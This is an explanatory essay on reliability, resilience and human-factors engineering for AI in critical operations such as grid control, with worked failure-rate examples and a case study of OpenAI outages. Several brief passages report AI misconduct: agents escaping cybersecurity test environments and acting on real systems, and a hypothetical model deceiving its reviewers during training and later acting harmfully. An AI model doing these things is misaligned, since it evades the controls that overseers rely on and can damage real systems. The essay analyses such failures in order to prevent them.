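# Reliability engineering, resilience and human factors for AI systems in critical operations

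## What the three engineering disciplines do, and what makes a learned component different

Reliability engineering, resilience engineering and human factors are engineering disciplines that aim to keep complex systems working and safe. Power companies, airlines and hospitals have used them for decades. These organisations now also use AI systems with learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a written specification. Examples include a model that forecasts electricity demand and the language model behind a chatbot. Engineers disagree about how far methods developed for pumps, relays and conventional software apply to learned components.

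Reliability engineering is the study of how often systems fail. It grew out of the American armed forces' trouble with electronic equipment, especially vacuum tubes, during and after the Second World War. Resilience engineering is the study of how systems keep functioning through disturbances, recover from them and adapt to ones nobody planned for. Safety researchers including Erik Hollnagel and David Woods established it in the early 2000s because they were dissatisfied with accident analyses that stopped at a broken part or an operator's mistake. Human factors is the study of how people and machines work together. It dates from wartime aviation, when psychologists traced many supposed pilot errors to confusing cockpit controls.

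*Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) combines the three disciplines in one framework for AI. It assigns reliability to the period before deployment, resilience to the period after it, and human factors to both. The division is less clear in practice, since reliability engineers also count failures after deployment.

### Measuring failure and repair

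A failure is a departure from the function that a system should perform under stated conditions. A system can fail by producing wrong output as well as by going down. The stated conditions, called the operating envelope, are the users, inputs, environment and tools that a reliability claim covers. If a pump guaranteed for clean water seizes on sand, the guarantee may still have been sound, because sand was outside the envelope.

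Reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function for a stated time under stated conditions. If T is the time at which the system fails, then

R(t) = P(T > t).

Take a pump that runs for 100 days on average before it fails, and that a crew then needs one day to repair. Its mean time between failures (MTBF) is 100 days and its mean time to recovery (MTTR) is one day. Availability is the share of time for which the system works:

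availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR) = 100 / 101, or about 99.0%.

The pump is therefore out of service for about three and a half days a year. A pump that failed every 100 hours and was running again after one hour would have the same availability but fail 24 times as often, so engineers rarely rely on one number.

The failure rate, or hazard rate, is the number of failures per unit of exposure among systems that have not yet failed. Exposure is the amount of use, measured in units such as hours, miles, demands or (for an AI agent) calls to a software tool. The hazard rate is h(t) = f(t) / R(t), where f(t) is the probability density of the failure time. If the pump fails purely at random, its hazard rate stays at 0.01 per day and R(t) = e^(−t/100). The pump then has a 74% chance of running for 30 days without a failure but only a 37% chance of reaching 100 days, so an MTBF of 100 days does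 not guarantee 100 days without a failure. The hazard rate of real machinery usually changes with age. It starts high because of manufacturing defects, falls and stays flat for a long time, then rises again as parts wear out, a pattern engineers call the bathtub curve.

Some equipment, such as a backup pump, stands idle until someone needs it. The useful measure for such equipment is the probability of failure on demand, the share of requests on which it fails to perform its function. A pump that fails to start on 2 of 500 attempts has a probability of failure on demand of 0.4%.

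Engineers also look for failures before they occur. In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team fills in a table of how each part can fail, what would cause the failure, what effect it would have and how it would be detected. One row for the pump might list a worn seal, the resulting loss of pressure and the pressure gauge alarm that would reveal it.

In a fault tree, the analyst works in the opposite direction, starting from an unwanted event, such as loss of cooling, and working down through the combinations of causes that could produce it, joined by AND and OR gates. Given probabilities for the causes at the bottom, the analyst can calculate the probability of the unwanted event.

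Redundancy means having more parts than the job needs, so that one can fail without stopping the function. Suppose a plant has two of the pumps above and either can do the work alone. If they fail independently, both are down at once about 0.01% of the time, or less than an hour a year.

Common-cause failure, in which several parts fail together because of a shared cause, invalidates that calculation. If both pumps depend on one power line that is out 0.1% of the time, both are down at least ten times as often as calculated.

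### What sets a learned component apart

Much of the writing on AI and reliability concerns the use of AI to maintain equipment. *System Reliability Engineering in the Age of Industry 4.0* (Tordeux, Julitz and colleagues, 2024) reviews this work, in which models detect faults from vibration or temperature readings and predict a machine's remaining useful life so that crews can act before it breaks. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) separates this "AI for reliability" from the reliability of AI, where the deployed AI system itself may fail. The second problem is the concern here, although one product can raise both. In an example from Pan and colleagues, a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it and does the wrong thing, even though no single part appears to have failed.

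The most basic difference between a learned component and a pump is that the learned component has no complete specification. Engineers can write down what pressure a pump must deliver and check it with a gauge. People train a model on examples because they cannot write the rule. For instance, no document lists every possible X-ray and whether it shows a tumour. Testers can only compare the model's output with known answers on a sample of cases. Pan and colleagues therefore require a definition of failure, an operating envelope and documented evidence before anyone claims reliability for an AI system.

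Errors also arise differently than in mechanical equipment. Two identical pumps fail on different days because they wear at different speeds, but a trained image classifier does not wear. If it misreads a particular X-ray, it will normally misread it every time, and so will every copy of the same model in other hospitals. Apparently random failures come mostly from which inputs happen to arrive, so a failure rate measured in one hospital depends on both the model and that hospital's patients, and may not hold in the next. Conventional software has this property too. Mishra and colleagues therefore treat AI reliability as a close relative of software reliability, but one that depends far more on the environment in which the model runs.

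That environment changes over time. Drift is a change in the inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, that makes a trained model less accurate. Mishra and colleagues liken it to rapid ageing, using the example of a model that misclassifies the sentiment of social media posts as slang changes. The comparison is useful for planning maintenance, but a pump ages through internal changes, whereas a drifting model can stay exactly as it was when tested. Inspecting the model alone would then reveal no fault, and all its copies can lose accuracy at the same time.

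Suppliers also replace learned components often, sometimes within months, so an operator with ten years of records on one type of pump may have only a few months of records on its current model. Mishra and colleagues call AI systems "better than new" repairable systems, because developers intend each release to outperform the last. But a release that does better on average can still do worse on inputs that matter to a particular user. Pan and colleagues conclude that evidence expires when the model, its collection of reference documents or its tools change, and that engineers must retest whatever the change affects. Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) points out that American grid security standards demand rigorous change management, which companies may find difficult when they update AI models frequently.

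Language models add variation between runs because they usually pick each next word with some randomness, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Pan and colleagues count a correct conclusion reached through invalid reasoning as a failure, because the same reasoning may be used to authorise an action. They count it as a success when a system detects that the support for its conclusion is incomplete and hands the case to a person.

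### AI in critical operations in 2026

Public records give only a partial picture of where essential services use learned components, and regulators have started asking about it. In August 2026, according to Mondaq, no American state utility commission had issued guidance on AI in utility operations, and only Arizona's had opened a formal examination. New York's commission voted in September to require utilities to report on their AI twice a year. WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026) lists facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service among the uses. Connecticut's attorney general petitioned for a similar inquiry in October. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reports that his office knows the state's utilities use AI, but the extent of that use is not public.

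Industry surveys suggest that ambition for AI is ahead of its deployment. POWER Magazine's *Empowering the Grid* cites an October 2025 survey of more than 160 energy executives in which 96% called AI a strategic focus, but 42% were still exploring it or in the early stages of using it.

The most detailed account of a working system in a grid organisation comes from a vendor, so it should be read with some caution. Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* describes software that his company, OATI, built with the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid and coordinates reliability across much of the western United States. Power companies must ask permission to take equipment out of service, and reviewing the requests takes about 40 hours of analysts' time for each day of outages. AI agents now go through more than 500 next-day requests in under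 eight minutes each night and flag anomalies before the reviewers, who keep final authority, start work. Khuhro reports the system's speed but not its rates of missed or false flags, which a reliability engineer would want first.

Other grid bodies also describe an advisory role for AI, often as a plan. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) presents machine learning as a way to give real-time recommendations to the people who run the Texas grid. Woodhouse (2026) describes how the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which balances electricity supply and demand in Great Britain, plans to add machine learning to its dispatch software and decision-support tools. The US Energy Department is funding AI tools to support operators in real time, according to Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026). The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research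 body, has recruited more than 25 organisations to develop a shared method of judging such tools. The method will cover failure modes and levels of autonomy, according to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*.

How much an AI system can do without human approval varies between sectors. A self-driving car steers and brakes without anyone approving each action, while a radiology model typically marks an image for a doctor to judge. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) argues that AI is becoming essential to running the energy grid, transport and communications, and that people will have fewer opportunities to intervene in real time. For grid control rooms, "essential" looks premature on the evidence above, since California's reviewers could go back to doing the work more slowly. The warning about intervention is more plausible, because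 staff who stop doing a task get out of practice. The paper adds that AI itself depends on data centres, power and telecommunications, so a failure in either AI or this infrastructure can spread to the other.

### A grid adviser as an example

Each day, a hypothetical AI adviser in a power-grid control room recommends how many megawatts of reserve the grid operator should hold in each half hour of the next day. Reserve is generating capacity kept on standby in case demand exceeds the forecast or a power station stops without warning. Too little reserve raises the risk of blackouts, and too much wastes money. A forecasting model trained on past weather, demand and generation produces the number, and a language model writes a short explanation. The adviser cannot start or stop a generator, and a human controller accepts or changes the number it recommends.

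The example is close to real practice. NESO used to recalculate its reserve volumes twice a year, when the clocks changed. NESO's *Dynamic Reserve Setting innovation project seeks to reduce balancing costs* describes a machine-learning tool that sets them a day ahead and that, in initial results, let NESO hold an average of about 300 megawatts less in each period. Control room staff insisted on an explanation with every recommendation. A smaller reserve is an improvement only if the grid remains as secure as before, and NESO planned to run the tool alongside its existing one for up to a year to check its accuracy. Accounts differ on whether the tool has gone live. *National Energy System Operator*, a page by the tool's developer, the Smith Institute, describes the savings as still to come, while a project record hosted by the Energy Networks Association credits the model with savings already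 delivered.

The hypothetical adviser makes 48 recommendations a day, or 17,520 a year, so a single recommendation is a natural unit of exposure. Even if its computers were available 99.9% of the time, it could recommend too little reserve on every still, foggy winter morning because the training data contained few such mornings. Its accuracy could drift as rooftop solar grows. A new version could fix the error on foggy mornings but introduce one on hot afternoons, and the written explanation could change from one run to the next on identical data. Deciding what counts as a failure also takes some care. The operator accepts a small risk of shortfall by design, so one half hour with too little reserve does not prove that the recommendation was wrong.

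Engineers hold four main views on how to make such an adviser dependable. Mishra, Pan and their colleagues would treat it much as they treat other equipment, by defining its failures, measuring how often they occur for a given amount of use, and correcting and retesting the system. Advocates of system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a form of hazard analysis, would study how the adviser, the controller and the grid affect one another, looking for control actions that are unsafe even when no part has failed. Resilience engineers would strengthen the control room's ability to notice trouble, carry on without the adviser and recover. Others would surround the adviser with simpler parts that engineers can verify, such as one that enforces a fixed minimum reserve whatever the adviser recommends.

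A control room could use all four, but their supporters disagree on four questions. Can anyone define and count an AI system's failures well enough to state a failure rate? Can testing show that dangerous failures are rare, and for how long does the result hold? Does a second model provide a real backup if both models learned from the same data or came from the same supplier? Does having a person check the output make the combined system more reliable?

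## The case for measuring AI systems by their failure rates

Commercial aviation is the usual example of an industry that became safer by counting its failures. Fatal accidents per flight are a small fraction of what they were in the 1960s. Since then, investigators have looked for the cause of each crash, manufacturers and airlines have changed their designs and procedures in response, and the accident rate has shown whether the changes were working. Mishra et al. and Pan et al. want the same process for AI systems.

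A big attraction of measuring failure rates is that nobody has to understand how a model works inside. A hospital can count the tumours that a radiology model misses, then tell whether the latest update helped and whether a rival product would do better. Without a count, it has only staff impressions and the supplier's claims. Mishra and colleagues also want regulators and insurers to use failure rates, which would require companies to measure failures in the same way.

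It is hard to say how much of aviation's improvement came from counting failures. Aircraft also gained more reliable engines and better radar, and some of that progress would have happened anyway. Mishra and colleagues offer aerospace and nuclear power as models for AI regulation without examining how much counting contributed. Counting probably helped engineers choose which problems to work on. But airlines also had records of their flights and a legal duty to report accidents, and most users of AI have neither. *Ensuring AI's trustworthiness*, a blog post on the OECD's AI policy site that sets out much the same approach, suggests that regulators require transparent incident reporting. It also calls reliability engineering "not a cure-all" for AI safety.

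### Five parts and their combined reliability

Mishra and colleagues divide an AI system into five subsystems: data, model, computing infrastructure, code and software, and the people who build, deploy and use it. Each needs work both before and after deployment. Before launch, the team checks the data for gaps and unrepresentative samples, tests the model's robustness, tests whether the servers can carry the expected load, reviews the code, and analyses how developers are likely to err. After launch, it watches for drift in the data, deals with attacks on the model, handles outages and growth in demand, patches the code, and looks out for misuse and over-reliance among users.

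The framework emphasizes prevention most because, as a project goes on, changes cost more and the team has less control over the design. This pattern comes from large construction and engineering projects and only partly fits AI. A developer can often return to an earlier version of a model quickly and cheaply, but discovering after launch that the training data left out a whole group of patients is much more expensive.

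After deployment, each release of a "better than new" system acts as a repair, and engineers use what they learn from monitoring one version to build the next. But the possible recoveries that Mishra and colleagues list include one that leaves the system worse than before.

To estimate the reliability of the whole system, they multiply the reliabilities of the five parts:

R_AI(t) = R_data(t) × R_model(t) × R_compute(t) × R_software(t) × R_human(t).

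Suppose a system needs all five of its parts to work, and each part independently has a 99% chance of getting through a month without failing. The system's chance is then 0.99⁵, or about 0.951, so it fails in about one month out of 20. Replacing the model, which is one of the five parts, with a perfect one would raise the system's chance only to 0.961. This is a useful reminder for companies that spend most of their effort on the model that the other parts matter too.

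The formula assumes that the parts fail independently, which Mishra and colleagues say may need more thought for highly integrated systems. In this example the assumption makes little difference. The system would get through 95% of months if no two parts ever failed in the same month, and 99% if all five always failed together. The assumption matters far more when one part is supposed to back up another.

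A bigger problem is that the product formula has no term for a person who catches a mistake, so including a human can only lower the calculated reliability. If 1% of the hypothetical grid adviser's recommendations are bad and the controller catches half of those without spoiling any good ones, the pair fail 0.5% of the time. The formula would give a failure rate above 1%.

The formula also needs a sensible period for each part. If one in 1,000 of the adviser's recommendations is wrong, and errors are independent, the adviser has a 95% chance of making a day's 48 recommendations without an error but only a 24% chance of going 30 days without one. A monthly figure suits a server, but for a forecasting model the probability of failure on demand is easier to interpret, and it can be estimated separately for trivial and dangerous errors.

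### Drift, ageing and human error

To plan maintenance, Mishra and colleagues propose a measure called mean time to data drift, the average time until the data reaching a model differ significantly from the data it learned from. If f_D(t) is the probability density of that time, then

mean time to data drift = ∫₀^∞ t f_D(t) dt.

In practice, a team runs a statistical test that compares incoming data with the training data, and records how long after each deployment the test first shows a significant difference. If five versions of the adviser drifted after 4, 5, 5, 7 and 9 months, the mean would be six months. Retesting every six months would have come too late for three of the five, so the spread matters as much as the mean.

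The result also depends on where the team sets the threshold. With enough data, a statistical test will flag differences too small to affect the model's accuracy. It can also miss a serious change, because the relation between inputs and correct outputs can shift while the inputs look the same. For example, if many homes install heat pumps between two equally cold winters, electricity demand will be higher in the second. A team therefore has to track forecast errors alongside the inputs.

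Drift corresponds to the rising end of the bathtub curve, where old machinery starts to wear out. Mishra and colleagues extend the curve to human error. Early failures come from design mistakes, mislabelled data and users without enough training. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began producing offensive posts shortly after its release in 2016 because its developers had not foreseen how people would provoke it. They place unpredictable encounters between people and machines in the flat middle of the curve, and cite the 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. Late failures come from fading skills and feedback loops, as when a video site keeps recommending what a user already watches until the choice becomes very narrow.

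The Uber case does not fit its place on the curve very well. Mishra and colleagues write that the developers had not adequately trained the system for pedestrians who behave irregularly. If so, the car had the same weakness on every trip. Spare parts and repair crews, which engineers use to deal with random failures, would not have helped, because the car needed a different design. The flat part of the curve also may not exist for a model that its supplier replaces every few months. *Ensuring AI's trustworthiness* describes several overlapping bathtub curves instead of one. In that case, an MTBF averaged over several releases may not describe any of them.

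The framework's main tool for human error is the Human-Centric AI Reliability Model, which assigns methods to four phases. In the design phase, engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and estimate human error probabilities. The American nuclear industry uses an established technique that breaks a task into steps and gives each a probability of error. For the adviser, a team could estimate how often a busy controller would accept a recommendation that is far too low.

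In the development phase, the team uses cognitive work analysis to study what information and decisions the controllers' work requires. It might find that controllers judge a forecast by comparing it with a similar past day, and add that day to the display. In early deployment, controllers try the system under realistic conditions while researchers check whether they understand what it is doing and what is likely to happen next. The developers use the results to retrain the model and improve the software. In the operation phase, staff monitor the system and adapt as people's behaviour and outside conditions change.

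This is a sensible order of work, but Mishra and colleagues do not report testing it. The error probabilities would also need new data, because figures for a nuclear operator reading a gauge are a poor guide to whether a controller will question a fluent explanation from a language model.

### OpenAI's outages as a case study

Mishra and colleagues try out their approach on OpenAI, which lists service incidents on a public status page. They took the incidents from 1 May to 21 October 2024, a period of 173 days, and assigned each to a subsystem. Code and software had the most, with 42, and 17 of those concerned ChatGPT alone. From these numbers,

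MTBF = 173 / 17, or about 10.2 days,

failure rate = 17 / 173, or about 0.098 per day.

The published table gives the MTBF correctly as 10 days but lists the failure rate as 9.8 "per day", which would mean a failure every two and a half hours. The unit should be failures per 100 days, and the other rates in the column have the same error.

Some of the totals are also wrong. The computing rows add up to 17, but their printed subtotal is 23. The model rows add up to 13, but their printed subtotal is 14. All the rows together add up to 83, the printed subtotals add up to 90, and the printed grand total is 91. Some events may lack a row because the authors could not identify the component. The ChatGPT estimate does not depend on these totals, but the method's main appeal is careful counting, so its totals should be accurate.

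The estimate is uncertain even with the arithmetic corrected. If failures arrive at random at a constant rate, 17 of them in 173 days are compatible with a true MTBF of about 6 to 17 days. OpenAI's image service had a single failure, so the table gives it an MTBF of 173 days, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from a month to 18 years. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge leaving the analysis of uncertainty to future work.

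The bigger limitation is that OpenAI decides what to post on its status page, and it posts service problems, not wrong answers. Mishra and colleagues define downtime to include periods when a system produces incorrect output, but their data cannot show such periods. Even the four events under "human" concern OpenAI's support platform, not human error. The ten-day figure therefore describes interruptions to the service. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) excludes availability and repair time from its measures because both depend more on the infrastructure that runs a model than on how the model behaves. The incident count is also not adjusted for usage. If twice as many people used ChatGPT with the same number of incidents, its reliability per request would improve, but its MTBF would stay the same.

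To decide which failures to fix first, Mishra and colleagues use a standard score from FMEA, the risk priority number:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection.

Teams usually score each factor from 1 to 10, giving a high detection score to failures that are hard to notice. The most common ChatGPT failure, a surge in demand that overloaded the service, happened seven times and scores 252. Most of the others happened once and score 36. Since 252 is seven times 36, demand surges seem to rank first only because they happened more often.

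The same failure has an impact score of 0 on the paper's other measure. Impact is severity multiplied by downtime, and the paper appears to record downtime in whole days, since it gives ChatGPT's mean time to recovery as 0 days. An outage of a few hours therefore scores 0, even though it could disrupt an afternoon's work for millions of people. The only failure with a score above 0 is a browser compatibility problem, which scores 3. An engineer guided by the risk priority number would add servers first, while one guided by the impact score would start with the browser problem. Both scores come from a list that leaves out two of the 17 events.

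Risk priority numbers can mislead even when a team scores them carefully. A catastrophic but rare and easily noticed failure might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, the same as a minor nuisance at 2 × 5 × 4. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) proposes ranking AI agents' failures by severity, probability and exposure instead, and sending the most severe to a person for review. That works for sorting failures that monitoring has already found, but it drops the detection score, the factor that draws attention to failures nobody notices.

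A related method, failure mode, effects and criticality analysis, ranks failures mainly by severity and probability. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) illustrates it with a model that learns to trick its human reviewers during training and later acts harmfully. The severity is catastrophic and the probability is "low but non-zero", so the criticality score is extreme. Because the probability is so vague, the ranking comes almost entirely from severity. The analysis can justify more research into such a failure, but it cannot provide a failure rate.

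Mishra and colleagues call their case study subjective and limited by the available data, and say they worked out the components from outside the company. They see a high early failure rate that settles down, as on the bathtub curve, but call this "purely suggestive". ChatGPT had been public for 17 months when their sample began, so at most they were seeing the early life of a new release. In a separate analysis of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, the average gap between incidents falls from 3,164 days in 1992 to 2 days in 2024. They accept that changes in reporting may explain part of the fall, and the growth in the number of AI systems must explain a good deal more.

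A newer dataset shows how much the definition of an outage matters. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) collects status reports from January 2025 to October 2026 for 17 companies that develop large AI models. Merging duplicates reduced the 5,291 reports to 3,085 incidents, of which 709 lasted between one and 24 hours and affected software developers. Across the 17 companies combined, a failure occurred every 3, 5 or 22 hours, depending on the count. All three figures are correct, but a company could look seven times as reliable as a rival by using a narrower definition.

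Wu also compared the outages with automated trading on the Ethereum blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour outage, about a third fewer traders released new trading programs, but programs already in use kept trading as usual. The supplier of a service cannot see that an outage disrupts one use and not another, so severity scores have to come from the service's users.

### From outages to wrong answers and wrong actions

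Pan and colleagues' programme covers more of the failures that a status page omits. Its definition of failure includes unacceptable ways of reaching a result, such as breaching privacy or using a tool without permission. The operating envelope also states the expected drift and any attacks the system should withstand. The evidence comes from both tests before deployment and monitoring afterwards.

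For the grid adviser, engineers might define two sorts of failure. Some are visible in a single recommendation, such as when it relies on an out-of-date weather file or its explanation contradicts the numbers. Others are visible only in the total. If the operator accepts a shortfall of reserve in 0.3% of half hours, it should expect about 13 shortfalls per quarter. Fourteen would be weak evidence of a problem, but 40 would be a failure even if no single recommendation was clearly wrong. The envelope would specify the region, the weather supplier and the amount of solar power for which the engineers had tested the adviser.

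The envelope is much harder to write for an AI agent working on the open internet. Rabanser and colleagues point out that such an agent may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that its designers did not list. A failure rate measured on one set of tasks then has no clear population it applies to.

Once engineers have defined failure, Pan and colleagues sort failures into four levels according to where they arise:

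- Component failures include wrong predictions, drift, invented facts, slow responses and broken data feeds.
- Operating-loop failures happen when a system picks the wrong tool, relies on old information, skips a check, or keeps retrying when it should stop and ask for help. Each separate output may look fine.
- Agent-conduct failures are actions outside what the system has permission to do, or actions that violate honesty, privacy or oversight requirements.
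- Network and governance failures arise among several systems or in the organisation that runs them, for instance when an error spreads from one agent to others or nobody is responsible for approving changes.

One incident can involve failures at several levels. Pan and colleagues discuss recent cybersecurity tests in which AI agents escaped their test environments and affected real systems. An agent found a route to the outside, which the researchers count as a component failure. The checks in its operating loop also failed, because it continued past the intended boundary. Its actions on real systems were unauthorised conduct, and the weak supervision of the test was a governance failure. Closing the route alone would have left the other three problems in place.

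The levels are useful because they lead to different remedies. More training data may fix a wrong prediction, but it will not stop an agent from misusing a password that it should never have had. Pan and colleagues would specify an agent's job as carefully as a junior operator's but give it as little authority as untrusted software. A separate program that the agent cannot switch off would check each action against the agent's permissions. The grid adviser cannot control any equipment, so most of its likely failures are in its components and operating loop. That would change if the operator let it buy reserve by itself.

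### A failure analysis for the grid adviser

Pan and colleagues adapt FMEA to AI by adding the level of each failure and the signal that would reveal it. Four rows for the grid adviser, adapted from their general table, might look like this:

| Failure mode | Level | Cause | Effect | How staff would notice | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little reserve on days of broken cloud | Component | Rooftop solar has grown since training | Shortfall when cloud covers the panels | Forecast errors grow in this type of weather | Retest on recent days; use a fixed reserve rule until the model passes |
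| Recommendation uses yesterday's weather | Operating loop | The new file is late and the software does not check its date | Reserve suits the wrong day | File date does not match the forecast date | Withhold the recommendation and alert the controller |
| Explanation gives a false reason | Component and operating loop | The language model adds a reason that the forecast did not use | Controller accepts a bad number or rejects a good one | Explanation contradicts the input data or changes between runs | Check the text against the inputs; show only the numbers if it fails |
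| New version underestimates demand on hot afternoons | Governance | Supplier updates the model without a local test | Repeated shortfalls in summer | Recommendations shift after an update | Approve each version before use; keep the old one ready |

Scoring the rows can also help with design. Suppose the team gives both the solar problem and the late weather file a severity of 7 and an occurrence of 4. A date check catches the late file at once, so it gets a detection score of 2 and a risk priority number of 56. The solar problem could go unnoticed for months, so it gets a detection score of 8 and a risk priority number of 224. If engineers build a monitor that tracks forecast errors separately for each type of weather, the detection score might fall to 3 and the risk priority number to 84, because staff would find out about the problem much sooner even though the model itself hasn't improved.

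An FMEA still depends on what its team can imagine, and each row covers one failure. It would miss a combination such as a late weather file on the first day of a new model version, with an inexperienced controller on duty.

Pan and colleagues also suggest a measure of risk that uses real quantities where data exist:

risk ≈ P(violation) × average severity of a violation.

The average cost of an AI agent's failures is hard to estimate if most are minor and a few are catastrophic. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 failures cost £1,000 each and the remaining one costs £50 million. The average cost is then about £51,000. But a log of 300 failures has a 74% chance of containing none of the expensive ones, and anyone using that log would put the average at £1,000. Reliability engineers have the same difficulty with nuclear plants and dams. There they can partly make up for the lack of accident data with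 knowledge of how steel and concrete break, but they have no comparable theory of how language models fail.

### Reporting failures and checking the corrections

The last part of the programme is a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS). Staff report each failure with the version, the conditions and the amount of use. Analysts look for the cause, engineers correct it, and the team checks whether the failure rate has fallen. Engineers call a sustained fall reliability growth. For AI, Pan and colleagues count retraining, a change of policy or a tighter limit on an agent's actions as a repair. They would treat a system's changes to itself the same way, with a version number, an independent test and a comparison of failures before and after.

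Suppose the adviser fails on 24 of its 17,520 recommendations in a year, or 1.4 per thousand. Engineers retrain it, and in the next six months it fails on 6 of 8,760, or 0.7 per thousand. The failure rate has halved, but if the retraining had done nothing, chance alone would produce six or fewer failures about one time in 12. The comparison is also unfair if the six months ran from spring to autumn, because the retrained adviser was not tested in winter. The team should compare similar seasons, or run both versions on the same days.

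Companies that run AI services already measure some of their failures. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 serious incidents at services that run large language models into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, the inference engine (the software that runs a trained model) and operations. The people who labelled the incidents agreed closely, scoring about 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This suggests that engineers can classify these failures consistently, which they must do before they can count them. The study also links causes to fixes and outcomes, though it describes the evidence for particular fixes as only "directional".

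Fixes that restore a service do not always remove the cause of the failure. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the serious incidents in generative AI services, but code changes made up only 7.6% of the fixes. Engineers on call are under pressure to restore the service, so they often go back to an earlier version and leave the bug for later. That is reasonable during an outage, and some of those bugs may have been fixed properly later. A reporting system has to record both when the service was restored and when the bug was fixed, or a short recovery time will hide a recurring fault.

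For AI agents, most of the records the loop needs do not exist yet. Pan and colleagues say the main obstacle is a lack of measurement infrastructure, not a lack of categories. Incident collections describe what went wrong but rarely how much the system was used, so engineers can use them to find similar cases but usually not to calculate a failure rate. California's records of safety drivers taking over from self-driving cars are an exception because they include mileage. Most controlled studies of agents are preprints that use simulated tasks or faults the researchers made up. Until field records exist, Pan and colleagues regard their recommended controls as good practice with an unmeasured effect on failure rates. They recommend requiring human approval for irreversible actions and having engineers write down the full case for a system's reliability before giving it more autonomy.

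### The failures these methods handle well

Microsoft's records suggest that established methods suit a large share of the failures that disrupt AI services. Among the serious incidents Chen and colleagues analysed, 49.8% were slow or degraded service and 35.7% were failed deployments. These resemble failures of any cloud service. Engineers can define them in advance, automatic monitors can count them, and server logs record how much the service is used. Redundant servers, load tests and a quick return to the previous version are proven remedies.

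The remaining 14.5% were invalid inferences, where the service ran but its output was wrong or unusable. Users often had to report these. One Microsoft monitor in the study raises an alarm when more than 4% of calls to a service fail within an hour, but it counts a call that returns a fluent wrong answer as a success. People rather than monitors reported 38.3% of all generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. False alarms were also more common, at 11.0% against 3.8%. Part of the gap may close with time, since nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview. The true share of wrong answers is probably above 14.5%, because many users will not notice an error or bother to report it.

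Errors are easier to manage when the correct answer is known soon afterwards. A grid operator knows each day's actual demand by the next morning, so it can count its forecasting model's errors, spot drift within weeks and check whether retraining helped. A hospital may not learn that a model missed a tumour until the patient comes back a year later, and by then the supplier may have replaced the model twice.

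## The case for analysing control and interaction instead of component failure

Failure rates measure reliability, but a reliable system can still be dangerous. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, illustrates this with the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999. Sensors in its legs were meant to detect touchdown, but they could also give a brief false signal when the legs unfolded during the descent. Engineers knew this, but the software's written requirements did not mention it. The software most likely treated the false signal as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface, even though both the sensors and the software did what their specifications required.

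An unreliable system can also be safe. A railway signal that turns red whenever its wiring breaks may delay trains every week without endangering anyone. Similarly, if the grid adviser crashes often and the controller falls back each time on a generous fixed reserve, the operator wastes money but customers still have power.

Leveson argues that many accidents happen even though every part works as designed. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), which applies her methods to an AI tool, makes the stronger claim that "most" accidents in complex, software-intensive systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control. This is hard to verify because investigators can often attribute the same accident to either a broken part or poor design, but the case for analysing control and interaction holds even if the claim is true of many accidents rather than most.

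Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology who trained in control engineering, applies Leveson's lessons to AI. His *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes the lessons that reliable components are not enough for safety, that probabilistic methods cannot guarantee safety, and that operators' errors are a product of their environment. He would therefore look for hazards in the whole system, including the people and organisations around the model. In a later paper, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), he criticises the wider debate for remaining confined to technical terms.

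### Safety as a control problem

In Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a system is safe as long as it stays within its safety constraints, such as a minimum distance between two aircraft. Controllers enforce these constraints. A controller can be a person, a program, a company department or a regulator, and one controller often supervises another.

Every controller sends control actions to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller has a process model, which is its representation of that process, and a way of choosing actions based on the model. A thermostat's process model is the temperature at its sensor. If someone puts a lamp next to the sensor, the heating will stay off while the room gets cold, even though the thermostat, the lamp and the boiler all work. The Mars lander had the same problem because its software's process model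 wrongly showed the spacecraft on the ground.

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply this to AI. They point out that an AI component can behave exactly as its developers trained it to and still contribute to a loss. They are particularly concerned about timing, because an AI system may act much faster than the person controlling it.

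### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Mishra and colleagues place this crash among random failures. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the findings of its investigation in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

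The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then switched between classifications including "other" and "bicycle". Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not work out that she was walking into the car's path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent, but then suppressed hard braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to stop the car from braking violently at false alarms, and relied on the human operator to step in. The operator was looking at her phone, which was streaming a television show.

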